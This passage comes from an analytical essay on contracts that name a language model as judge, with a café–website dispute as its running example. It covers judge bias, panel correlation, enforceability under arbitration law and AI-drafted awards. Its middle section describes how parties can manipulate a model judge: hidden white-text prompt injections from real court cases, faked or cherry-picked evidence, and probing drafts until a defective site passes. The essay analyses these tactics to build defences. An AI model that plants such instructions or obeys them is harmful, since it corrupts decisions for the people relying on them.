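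A judge can also favour one kind of seller over another. Suppose the café's judge approves 95% of sound sites with a conventional look but only 80% of sound sites with an unusual one. A conventional designer who always does sound work earns $7,600 on average from an $8,000 contract. An equally good designer with an unusual style would have to charge $9,500 to earn the same. Over hundreds of jobs, a designer's gains and losses from random mistakes roughly even out, but the losses from this bias keep adding up.

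Correcting the pass rate can hide this bias. Suppose 80% of the conventional designers' sites are sound and 90% of the unusual designers' are, and the model catches 90% of defects in both groups. It approves 78% of the conventional sites and 73% of the unusual ones. If the platform measured the model's error rates only on conventional sites and applied them to everyone, the corrected pass rates would be 80% for the conventional designers and 74% for the unusual ones. The unusual designers would look worse even though more of their sites are sound, and the platform would trust the figure because it had been corrected.

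Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and a third judged the answers but was much better at spotting one model's mistakes than the other's. Applying the same judge error rates to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the more accurate model was less accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups that the judge may treat differently, such as short and long answers. This works only if somebody suspects the difference beforehand and collects enough human labels in each group.

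### Do more judges help?

A panel of three judges, each right 90% of the time, gives the right majority verdict if all three are right or exactly two are. If their mistakes are independent, the probability is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If three judges are each wrong on 10% of sites and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three make their mistakes on the same sites, the majority is still wrong on 10%, and if every mistake is shared by exactly two judges, its error rate rises to 15%.

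Real panels fall somewhere in between. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. With *n* judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

One study tested ten models with an average correlation of 0.206. Even when all ten agree, they count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a nine-model panel counts as about two. The six models that interpreted hidden contract clauses had a correlation of 0.54, so by the same formula they count as about 1.6 independent judges.

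Running one model several times is cheaper, but it removes only random mistakes. Yagubyan ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times on each of 29 comparisons and treated the majority as the reference verdict. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 runs to match it 90% of the time and 11 runs to match it 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95%. The reference verdict may also be wrong. A model that always undervalues unusual sites would reach the wrong answer more reliably with 11 runs than with one.

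### Are people more consistent?

People also disagree about the same case. In the car accident experiment, the federal judges split almost evenly between right and wrong answers, so two picked at random would have disagreed about half the time. GPT-5 was always right. But there may be no right answer to whether a website is pleasing.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that people choosing the better of two chatbot conversations agreed with one another 82.7% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. Qwen 3's agreement with itself was higher, at 0.56, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Two people may disagree because their tastes differ, which can't explain why a model contradicts itself. A fair comparison would have the same people judge the same work again after they had forgotten their first answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that the standard collections of human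 ratings don't include such repeat ratings.

Comparing models with arbitrators is harder still, because arbitration is usually private and parties rarely pay to have the same dispute decided twice. An arbitrator's inconsistency is therefore rarely seen, whereas it is cheap to run a model repeatedly on the same case. The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand text comparisons. Inspecting a whole website would cost more, but the café and the designer could probably still afford to run the case ten times to see whether the verdict changes.

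## What happens when a party tries to mislead the model?

Running the café's case ten times won't help if somebody has tampered with what the model reads, because all ten runs use the same material. Researchers who grade chatbot answers rarely have this problem, since the people who supply the answers usually don't care which one wins. But the designer and the café each have $8,000 at stake, and both supply material that the model reads. The designer supplies the website, and the café supplies the brief and the complaints.

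Error rates measured on ordinary material may understate how often a model will err when it judges work done under a contract. If a model misjudges 5% of websites, a designer who finds out what those sites have in common can build the next one with the same features.

The designer could hide an instruction to the model in the files, fake a booking confirmation, send only flattering screenshots, or build the site to score well with the model rather than to suit customers. The café has similar options. Both can sway the decision by influencing what the model sees, whereas the traders who voted on their own bets needed a say in the decision itself.

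### Instructions that people can't see

Prompt injection means placing text in submitted material to make a model treat it as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the parties' documents as text, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if it came from the operator. The sentence can reach the model even if people can't see it on the page, because software usually extracts the text stored in a file and ignores its appearance. The Brazilian lawyer Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, compares this to slipping a handwriting expert a note with instructions to ignore the signs of forgery.

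The first American court to punish a party for trying to mislead an AI model was probably the Connecticut Superior Court, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In July 2026, Elliott filed motions containing tiny white text that told any AI system to side with the plaintiff. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the filings on paper.

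*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the order by the judge, Spader, at length. The plaintiff, Elliott, hid more text after the court warned against it, and again on the morning of the hearing. Elliott said the first instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were jokes. Spader didn't believe this. On 6 August he banned Elliott from filing electronically but let the lawsuit continue with paper filings.

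Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side talks to the judge without the other side knowing. Elliott was free to address an AI system in visible words that the company could read and answer, so Spader treated the concealment as evidence of bad intent. He punished the attempt even though his court doesn't use AI to review filings and the text had no effect on any ruling.

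Elliott defended the audit in an email that 404 Media published in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Elliott argued that if no AI read the filing, the hidden text did nothing, and if one did, the audit exposed that. But an AI system that obeyed the text would also have favoured Elliott's motion. An honest auditor could have asked for something harmless, such as a particular word in the reply.

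404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against it and, when asked, answered that it had noticed and ignored the hidden text. That is only one run, and the motion may have been bad enough to lose anyway. A proper test would submit the motion many times with and without the hidden text and compare the rulings. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* reports that lawyers who tried similar experiments found that some models flagged hidden text and others didn't. *Prompt Injection* (Ben Ammar and Shearman, 2026) reports that, in controlled studies, hidden instructions can sway AI-assisted evaluations such as peer review and grant assessment.

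The Brazilian case came a few months earlier, in a labour court in Parauapebas. A worker was claiming about R$842,500 for overtime, severance and other payments. In the petition, the worker's lawyers hid an instruction for AI systems to answer it superficially and not challenge its documents. The defendant answers the petition, so the most likely target was software used by the employer's lawyer. Similarly, if the café's owner asks a chatbot to list the site's faults, text hidden in the site could weaken the complaint before the judge reads it.

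The employer never appeared in court, so the instruction could not have misled anyone on that side. The court still fined the lawyers 10% of the claim, about R$84,250, in a judgment of 12 May 2026. It held that they committed the offence by filing the document, whether or not it misled anyone. The client did not have to pay any of the fine, because drafting the petition was the lawyers' job, and won part of the claim.

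Accounts differ on who found the hidden text. Ben Ammar and Shearman credit Galileu, the court's AI system, while Sagin writes that the court noticed something odd about the document and changed the font colour. Sagin also says that Brazilian courts' systems mostly rely on human review and seem to have few filters for hidden text.

Brazil has had other cases. The bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation for using hidden commands, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). A labour court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer, according to the OECD's AI-written summary, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). Courts can punish only the attempts that someone notices, so the number of successful attempts is unknown.

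### False evidence

A model can also reach the wrong verdict by reasoning correctly from a false record. A false record apparently led to the wrong verdict on a bet about the weather in Paris, although no language model was involved.

On 15 April 2026, the temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. Then it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Polymarket used that weather station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. One trader who had bet $119 on a high above 18°C made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). A similar spike had occurred on 6 April. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

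The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the police about suspected tampering. The police were still investigating in late April, and nobody had publicly established how the spike happened. But the evidence of tampering was strong, because no other station in the area recorded the spike and humidity at the airport plunged at about the same time.

Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, was among those who alerted Météo-France. He was watching the station closely because his firm certifies insurance policies there that pay out when the weather meets set conditions. The bettors were lucky that someone else had a professional reason to care whether the readings were right. Polymarket switched to a device at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, but anyone who could tamper with that device could cause the same problem.

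People who produce evidence can also come under pressure. According to Insurance Journal, an Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes.

In the café's case, the designer could send a screenshot of a booking that never happened. Once the site runs on the café's own server, the owner could also break the booking form the night before the model tries it. The model has no independent source to check against, as it would with neighbouring weather stations, but the hosting company's records might show who changed the form and when.

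### True evidence, carefully chosen

The designer can mislead the model with genuine evidence. Suppose the booking form works only 60% of the time. If a neutral tester tried it three times, all three bookings would succeed about 22% of the time (0.6³). But a designer who tries it ten times will get at least three successes about 99% of the time, and can send the model screenshots of just those three. The screenshots don't show how many attempts the designer made, which the model would need to interpret them correctly.

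The owner can do the same with complaints. If 40 customers liked the site and three hated it, the owner can forward only three angry emails, all of them real.

One-sided argument is harder to object to, because parties are supposed to argue for themselves. The designer might attach six pages on why brown and mustard suggest warmth and nostalgia, while the owner writes only that the site is hideous. Neither is lying, but a judge swayed by the better essay will favour designers, who are used to explaining their choices to clients, over café owners.

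### Work made for the grader

A designer can also win by tailoring the site to what the model tends to rate highly. The file is then genuine and complete, but the café gets a site that wasn't designed for its needs.

Trial verdicts on drafts help an honest designer learn what the contract requires, but they also make it easier to mislead the model. Suppose the model catches 90% of defective sites, and a designer makes ten versions of a site that have the same defect but look different. If the model's mistakes on the ten versions are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The designer then submits the approved version, and if the mistake came from a stable quirk of the model, the model will probably repeat it.

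Some changes made to win the model's approval improve the work. If the model flags a broken button and the designer fixes it, the café is better off. But the café gains nothing if the designer leaves the menu hard to read and spends two days polishing the home page because the model gives it the most weight.

The problem grows when many contracts name the same model as judge. A layout that wins the model's undeserved approval under one contract could win it under all of them, whereas a persuasive witness in one trial has no effect on the next. Designers would soon tell one another about the layout, and those who refused to use it would look worse by comparison and might lose work.

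The platform could keep some of its checks secret, since a designer can't design for a test they don't know about. But secrecy makes it harder for honest designers to learn what the standard requires. Hall wanted a model judge to be predictable, but predictability also makes it easier to exploit.

### What the defences leave open

No single defence deals with all of this. The table gives a rough idea of how much each one helps.

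| Defence | Hidden instructions | False evidence | Selective evidence | Work made for the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides see everything the model reads | A lot | Some | Some | Little |
| Files converted to what a person would see | A lot | None | None | None |
| Evidence kept apart from instructions | Some | None | None | None |
| Authenticated photographs and logs | None | Some | Little | None |
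| A reply from the opponent | Some | Some | A lot | Some |
| Human review of the original material | A lot | Some | Some | Some |

**Showing both sides everything** the model receives follows from Spader's comparison of a hidden instruction to a secret communication. If the café receives the exact text and images that go to the model, an instruction is no longer secret. For a quick check, Sagin suggests copying all the text from a document into a plain editor, where hidden words become visible. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* likewise advises lawyers to examine the extracted text of their own filings and their opponents'.

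This works better for a ten-page petition than for a website with thousands of lines of code, which few café owners would read. An owner who asked another model to read the code would expose that model to the same hidden text. The owner also can't see the failed bookings that the designer never sent to the judge.

**Converting files** means giving the model a picture of each page instead of the text stored behind it. A system that reads only the picture won't pick up truly invisible words, but it may pick up faint ones. Elliott told 404 Media that the ban on electronic filing wouldn't necessarily keep obscured text out, because the text could survive on paper that the court later scans. An instruction in plain view would also survive, and a model might obey it.

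Websites also contain hidden text for good reasons, such as describing images for blind visitors. Removing all of it could make an accessible site look inaccessible, and a model that sees only pictures of the site can't check the code behind the booking form. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), from an advisory centre for the courts of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, suggests filters that remove suspicious text automatically. CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), from the National Council of Justice, which oversees most of Brazil's courts, instead recommends setting the text aside, recording where it came from and having a person look at it. The CNJ's approach suits the café better, because the text may be evidence of cheating or a legitimate image description.

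**Keeping evidence apart from instructions** usually means marking the documents as material to assess and telling the model to ignore any orders in them. This helps, but the warning is only text, and Sagin writes that no AI system is immune to prompt injection. CIJMG proposes having a second model check the first one's output for signs of manipulation. The second model might catch a crude attempt, but models often share weaknesses.

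CIJMG also recommends that judges use the model only to summarize or find information, and never to weigh evidence or decide the case, so that a hidden instruction has less to influence. This is sensible advice for a court, but the café can't follow it because it uses the model to weigh the evidence. CIJMG's own sample instructions depart from this advice by telling the model, if it finds a hidden command, to draft an order imposing the maximum fine on whoever inserted it.

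Even if someone checks the model's answer, the material it reads still needs protection. CNJ points out that a filter can block an answer that contains a password, but a summary distorted by a hidden instruction may look impartial. CNJ therefore suggests a fixed format in which the model cites the page or passage that supports each finding. If the café's model had to name the test that showed the booking form working, the owner could at least repeat it.

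**Authenticating photographs and logs** means showing where they came from and that nobody has changed them since. A camera that digitally signs each photograph would stop the designer from passing off an edited image of a working form as a photograph. A signature wouldn't have prevented the problem in the Paris bet. If someone tampered with the air around the sensor, the sensor still measured that air correctly, and a signature would only have certified that the reading was genuine. Three authentic photographs of successful bookings would also leave out the failed ones.

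It is better for the judge to make the bookings itself, at times that neither side chooses. Even this can fail if the site can recognize the judge. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when a test was running and reduced pollution only then.

**A reply from the opponent** is the best answer to selective evidence. The designer has no reason to mention that the form fails on older phones, but the owner does, because $8,000 is at stake. The reply helps only if the owner knows about the failure, has time to respond and explains it clearly. It may also fail if the owner writes it with a tool that the designer has misled, and the lawyers in Parauapebas apparently hoped to mislead their opponent's tool in this way. Ben Ammar and Shearman describe a similar problem for lawyers, who may not know that a witness has already run a document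 through an AI system.

Human review protects against hidden instructions, such as white text, because a reviewer who opens the site won't see them. But a reviewer who reads only the model's summary may approve a verdict that a hidden instruction produced. CNJ warns that without records of the sources, suspicious passages and uncertainties, human supervision can become a formality, especially where there are many cases. This is likely on a platform that pays someone $10 to approve each verdict. Even a careful reviewer can believe a faked log or three screenshots chosen to mislead.

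### Perjury and hired experts

Courts deter witnesses from lying, though they can't prevent it. Witnesses testify under oath, the other side can cross-examine them, and a proven lie can lead to prison, although prosecutions are rare. American federal courts may also reopen a judgment that a party won by fraud, generally within a year. If an escrow program pays the designer within minutes, the café may discover the fraud after the money is gone.

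A private judge also lacks a court's power to punish. Connecticut's rule on AI requires people to verify the software's output, and Spader noted that it doesn't cover someone who corrupts its input. He had no other rule about hidden instructions to apply, so he relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. An escrow program has no such authority and can impose only the penalties that the parties wrote into it.

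Whether a penalty deters cheating depends on its size. Suppose a designer has delivered a worthless site and expects a refusal. With no penalty, any chance of success makes cheating worth trying. With a penalty of 10% of the fee, like the one in Parauapebas, a successful attempt gains the $8,000 fee and a failed one loses $800. Cheating is still profitable on average if it works more than about 9% of the time, even if the café catches every failed attempt. Lawyers also risk losing their licences, but a freelance designer has no licence to lose.

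Both courts kept the punishment separate from the underlying dispute. Elliott's lawsuit continued, and the Brazilian worker won part of the claim. An escrow program that can only pay or refund cannot separate the two. If the designer hides an instruction in an excellent site, a refund gives the café a free website, and payment leaves the designer unpunished. A separate deposit would let the program pay for the site and still penalize the cheating.

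Expert witnesses are a closer comparison for selective evidence, because an expert can help one side without saying anything false. A party may consult five engineers and call only the one who agrees with it. Courts respond by making experts explain their methods and letting the other side question them and call its own experts. In England, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party paying them.

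Some of this scrutiny now covers experts' use of AI. In an environmental group's lawsuit against Shell, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the group in May 2026 to produce the prompts its expert, Naomi Oreskes, used to prepare a report. A higher judge put the order on hold while the group objects, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026).

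The prompts would matter for the same reason if the café and the designer each submitted a report from their own model. The café's owner might ask for a review in 20 different ways and submit only the harshest. If the contract required the owner to disclose only the prompt behind that review, the designer wouldn't learn about the other 19 reviews.

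## Will courts uphold a decision made by a model?

Suppose the model rejects the café's website, the escrow program refunds the $8,000, and the designer sues. How closely the court examines the model's decision depends largely on how the law classifies it.

### Three kinds of decision

A model's verdict may be a condition in a contract, like an architect's certificate or a named expert's answer. It may be an arbitral award, which is the decision of a private judge whom the parties chose instead of a court. It could also be a court judgment, if a state let a model act as a judge. The table gives the usual position in the United States.

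| Form | How the winner collects | What the loser can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual condition | Takes the escrowed money, or sues on the contract | Fraud, gross mistakes, departures from the contract's instructions |
| Arbitral award | Asks a court to confirm the award | Corruption, bias, an unfair procedure, a decision outside the arbitrator's powers |
| Court judgment | Uses the court's own powers of enforcement | Errors of law and clear errors of fact, on appeal |

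Courts give arbitration awards the least scrutiny. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, the winner can ask a court to confirm an award, and the court must do so unless one of a few listed exceptions applies. An ordinary mistake about the law or the facts isn't one of them. The Supreme Court has held that the parties can't add exceptions by contract. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) discusses that case at length.

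Without escrow, a designer who won would want the verdict to count as an arbitration award, because confirming an award is much simpler than suing for breach of contract. With escrow, the winner already has the money, and the loser has to go to court. If the designer lost and the verdict is an award, the designer generally has three months to challenge it and can't argue merely that the model was wrong. If the verdict is only a contractual condition, the designer usually has years and may win by showing that the model overlooked a booking form.

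Court judgments are the least likely of the three to be made by a model for now. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) supports the idea of AI judges but acknowledges that they would probably require changes to the American federal and state constitutions. Horton (2024) notes that some countries have begun to let AI systems resolve small claims, but expects AI adjudication in the United States to grow mainly in private arbitration.

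### The American Arbitration Association's system

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator for construction disputes in November 2025. Both sides must agree to use it, or the case goes to an ordinary arbitration. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, a case goes through these steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources.
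2. The AI summarizes each submission, and the parties correct any errors.
3. The AI writes a timeline and summaries of the case and its main issues, and the parties comment on them.
4. The AI analyses the main issues, and the human arbitrator reviews the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues the final version.

The parties never see the analysis or the draft award. If the café's dispute went through this process, the designer could point out that the AI had missed the booking page. But the designer wouldn't learn until the final award that mustard counted as a defect, and wouldn't know whether the arbitrator had decided that independently or had just left the AI's analysis unchanged.

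The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). A model can learn from such data how arbitrators usually decide. Gorer warns in *AI Arbitration* (2026) that it can also learn the arbitrators' biases, which outsiders would struggle to detect because awards are often confidential.

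The association advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper, but its page gives no error rate. It describes the speed figure as an early result, but both figures were circulating before there was much to measure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) repeats them while reporting that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a more optimistic estimate from the association, a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a cut of 40–50%.

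By December 2026 the American Arbitration Association had opened the system to commercial disputes, so the café's case might qualify if both sides agreed. But the system still handles a very small share of American arbitration. People filed 580,000 cases with the association in 2025.

A human reviewer may not make a model's decisions more accurate. *Don't Kill the Baby!* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) describes two experiments in which AI alone was more accurate than people working with its help. In an experiment by Vivian Lai and colleagues, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 54.6% of the time alone and 74% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 86.3% of the time. In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, the figures were 65% for people, 73% for people with AI and 75% for AI alone.

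Neither experiment involved law, and an experienced arbitrator should know much more about contracts than an online volunteer knows about fake reviews. Gorer has the opposite worry, that arbitrators will accept drafts too easily because people tend to trust a machine's recommendation. Either way, human review helps only if the arbitrator can tell which drafts are wrong.

Arbitrus removes the human arbitrator. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) promotes it as a way to resolve disputes for a flat $10,000, when it estimates they would otherwise cost $100,000. The $10,000 fee is still more than the café's whole contract is worth. Gandall is the chief executive of the company that owns Arbitrus, and McLaren is its chief technology officer.

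They claim that Arbitrus already performs as well as human arbitrators. In its opinions on 100 invented cases, they found no made-up sources, no incomplete answers and only two sources that didn't support the point they were cited for. These checks are useful, but an opinion can pass all of them and still favour the wrong side.

Gandall and colleagues also raise a legal problem with the trial verdicts that a designer might want on drafts. Arbitrus doesn't tell people in advance how it would rule, because doing so might count as partiality under the Federal Arbitration Act, a question they regard as unresolved. If the café's model were legally an arbitrator and gave the designer ten private trial verdicts, the café could have a reason to challenge the final one.

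### The arbitrator whose cases didn't exist

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator seemed to have let AI do his job. An adult care provider had claimed about C$1,225,000 from a public health authority for a period when it had beds ready but was not paid. Their agreement required a written notice of disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the notice followed in August 2024.

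The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard the parties for half a day and dismissed the claim as too late. To show that contractual deadlines are valid, he cited a law article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The closest match for the arbitral award was a labour tribunal's ruling about a deadline set by a statute rather than a contract.

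There was no direct proof that Jeanniot had used AI, and the health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence. Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed. All the sources that supported Jeanniot's own reasoning were fictitious, and the other cases he cited appeared only in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his decision and failed to check the result. In April 2026 he annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

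The problem was how Jeanniot had reached his decision, though the result may well have been right. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar contractual requirement to give notice within 120 days. Sheehan rejected the argument that the award violated public policy, and added that a mistake about the law wouldn't have been enough to annul it anyway.

The parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten names, and Sheehan held that they were entitled to his own decision and reasons. Sheehan quoted an observation from an earlier judgment that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down their reasons. If Jeanniot had looked up his sources and found they didn't exist, he might have reconsidered.

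The Quebec Superior Court left arbitrators considerable freedom to use AI. They may use it for help with research, translation and citations, provided they remain responsible for the decision. A court may uphold an award even if AI helped to draft it or some of its references are false, particularly when the AI's role was small or the issue was unimportant. Courts have to consider how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the process, and whether it affected the result.

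Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the Quebec court's decision as apparently the first to set aside an AI-drafted award. The decision could influence courts elsewhere because the rule it applied closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign arbitral awards.

### When both parties choose the model

In Jeanniot's case, the parties chose a person and apparently got a machine, whereas the café and the designer would choose a model openly, so Sheehan's main objection wouldn't apply to them. His reasoning might even support them, since he treated respect for the parties' chosen procedure as the basis of arbitration. If their contract names a particular model and the platform secretly substitutes a cheaper one, or an employee secretly overrules the model, the loser could argue, much as Jeanniot did, that the platform broke the agreed procedure.

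But Sheehan had other concerns that consent doesn't fully answer. He thought AI systems handle discretion poorly, may reproduce hidden biases and may weaken public trust in justice. The café and the designer can accept these risks for themselves, but that doesn't settle whether they can require a court to enforce the result.

### Must an arbitrator be a person?

The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't define "arbitrator", and whether a model can be one appears to be unsettled. Broyde and Mei argue that it can, whether or not AI counts as a person, because arbitration is voluntary and the parties can set their own standards of fairness. They think the law should respect the contract if both parties want a fast, cheap decision from a model.

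In *Stranger Disputes*, the law professor Szalai reaches the same legal conclusion from the statute's text, history and policy. Merchants campaigned for the Act in the 1920s because they wanted an efficient way to settle disputes, and Szalai reads it as leaving them free to choose the method. But he is troubled that arbitration clauses already block access to the courts, and he warns that companies could easily rewrite their contracts to replace human arbitrators with bots.

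Evans, who gives the fullest answer, says that parties may agree to obey a model, just as they may agree to flip a coin, and that contract law can hold them to the agreement. But he argues that only Congress can make the model's decision an award that courts must confirm. The Supreme Court now usually reads a statute's words as they were understood when Congress passed it, and legal dictionaries from the time of the arbitration statute defined an arbitrator as a "person".

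The dictionaries are weaker evidence than they seem, because no machine could arbitrate in 1925 and lexicographers had no reason to consider whether one might qualify. But a judge who follows the Supreme Court's approach closely may still find the dictionaries persuasive.

Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards* makes a cleverer argument from the grounds for overturning an award. A court may act if an arbitrator was corrupt, biased or guilty of misconduct. These are human failings, so the blog infers that Congress had human arbitrators in mind. This avoids a long argument about whether a machine can really think. (The blog's author and Evans began working on the subject together, so their agreement is not independent support.)

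Some of the grounds for setting aside an award could apply to a model's decision. A court may set aside an award "procured by corruption, fraud, or undue means", which could cover a designer who hides instructions to the model in white text. A court may also set aside an award if the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties gave, and a model could do that by ordering the designer to build a sixth page.

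A model's bias is harder to challenge under the Act. Courts look for an arbitrator's financial interests, relationships or favouritism. A model that consistently undervalues unusual websites has none of these, so a designer who could prove the pattern might still have no way to overturn the award. Evans calls this the "vacatur gap", and it is the best reason to doubt that the Act works for a model. A model's bias would recur in every case it decides, which makes it more serious than the many human mistakes that courts already leave uncorrected.

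Evans is right that Congress could solve this by writing new grounds for review. Until it does, the outcome is hard to predict. Letters Blogatory says its own argument might not win, because American courts have sometimes stretched the parties' freedom of choice to promote arbitration.

According to Evans, Portugal and the Netherlands require arbitrators to be human, and France requires it for domestic cases. The American Arbitration Association's system avoids most of the difficulty because a human issues the award. According to Letters Blogatory, this arrangement is probably lawful. After Jeanniot's case, it would be risky for an arbitrator to sign the AI's draft without checking it.

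### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The same classification covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as sorting documents, can fall outside the high-risk category.

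High-risk systems are legal, but their providers' duties include managing risks, keeping records and making human oversight possible. The Act's introductory text adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that humans must make the final decisions.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category. A provider should check which date is in force before relying on the delay.

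A European arbitration service that used a model to draft awards would probably be in the high-risk category. The café's escrow program is harder to classify because, if the model inspects every delivery before anyone has complained, it may only be checking a payment condition rather than resolving a dispute.

### Do people think an AI judge is fair?

Even if the law allows a model to decide, people may not think its decisions are fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) reports two experiments in which ordinary people saw proceedings before a human judge as fairer than otherwise similar proceedings before an AI judge. Innovation Origins reports that about 6,000 American adults took part in what appears to be the same research.

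The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when people could understand its decisions. The gap seemed to come mainly from doubts about whether an AI judge would be accurate and thorough. According to an early summary of the research, the gap could disappear, but Chen and colleagues wrote more cautiously in the later version that it was possible to reduce and "perhaps even eliminate" it. A hearing could therefore make an AI judge seem about as fair as a human judge who doesn't hold one, though human judges can also hold hearings.

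Giving reasons for a decision can also make it seem fairer. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found this effect in a study of decisions by public authorities with 4,250 participants. In the café's case, this suggests that the model should let both sides respond and then explain its verdict, which would take little extra effort.

Still, the people in these experiments had not lost $8,000, and someone who has may be less forgiving of either a machine or a human judge. A procedure can also seem fairer than it is, for example if the designer is invited to reply but the model would reach the same verdict whatever the designer wrote.

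### Persuasive opinions and human reasons

Volokh would assess an AI judge by the quality of its opinions, without asking whether it thinks as people do. Experienced evaluators, such as retired judges, would compare the model's opinions with those of ordinary judges without knowing who wrote which. If the model's opinions persuaded them at least as often as the average judge's, he would consider the model good enough for the job.

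Volokh suggests persuasiveness as the test because people often disagree about which legal answer is correct. This makes the test attractive for a term like "aesthetically pleasing". The café's model could write the best case for paying the designer and the best case for a refund, then choose the more persuasive one.

He would test fact-finding differently, using cases where the truth is known. This is sensible, because a well-written opinion can still be wrong about whether a booking form works.

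Jeanniot's award shows a risk in relying on persuasion, because its account of the law was plausible and might have persuaded a reader who didn't look up the sources. Volokh could answer that a good panel would check them and that retired judges have decades of practice at resisting manipulation. But the panel tests only a sample of opinions. A model that has learned to persuade could find arguments that reliably mislead even experts and use them in thousands of cases.

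Another objection is that the parties are owed a human being's reasons. Evans complains that when an AI system hears a case, "no mind considers their arguments" and nobody takes personal responsibility for the result. Sheehan similarly relied on the view that judges must justify their decisions themselves, even if someone else could supply a good justification afterwards.

A human arbitrator's explanation may also be a poor guide to why the designer lost. The judges in the war crimes experiment, for example, didn't mention their apparent sympathy for one defendant. But the designer can complain about a named person, who may lose future work or have to answer for misconduct.

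Suppose a model had written Jeanniot's award using the real case about the 120-day deadline, and a panel had found it entirely convincing. Volokh would have little reason to object to the opinion. Sheehan still might, because the parties had chosen Jeanniot to decide the case and he hadn't done so. The two positions are compatible because Volokh is asking whether a model is good enough to appoint, while Sheehan was asking whether the person the parties appointed had done the job.

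If the café and the designer knowingly appoint a model, the law seems to have little ground for requiring a human's reasons for a decision about an $8,000 website. American arbitrators often don't have to give reasons, and a contract can make payment depend on whether the owner honestly likes the work, without requiring the owner to explain. The argument is weaker when one side writes the terms and the other has to accept them. Horton expects AI arbitrators to spread mainly through this kind of forced arbitration. A designer who clicked "I agree" to join a freelance platform may never have noticed the clause that replaced a human arbitrator with a model.

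## How should such a clause be drafted and its judge tested?

The clause "An AI model will judge the website" leaves out nearly everything that could change the verdict. The café and the designer could both sign it in good faith while one expects a leading model to try out the whole site and the other expects a free chatbot to look at a screenshot.

### Naming the judge

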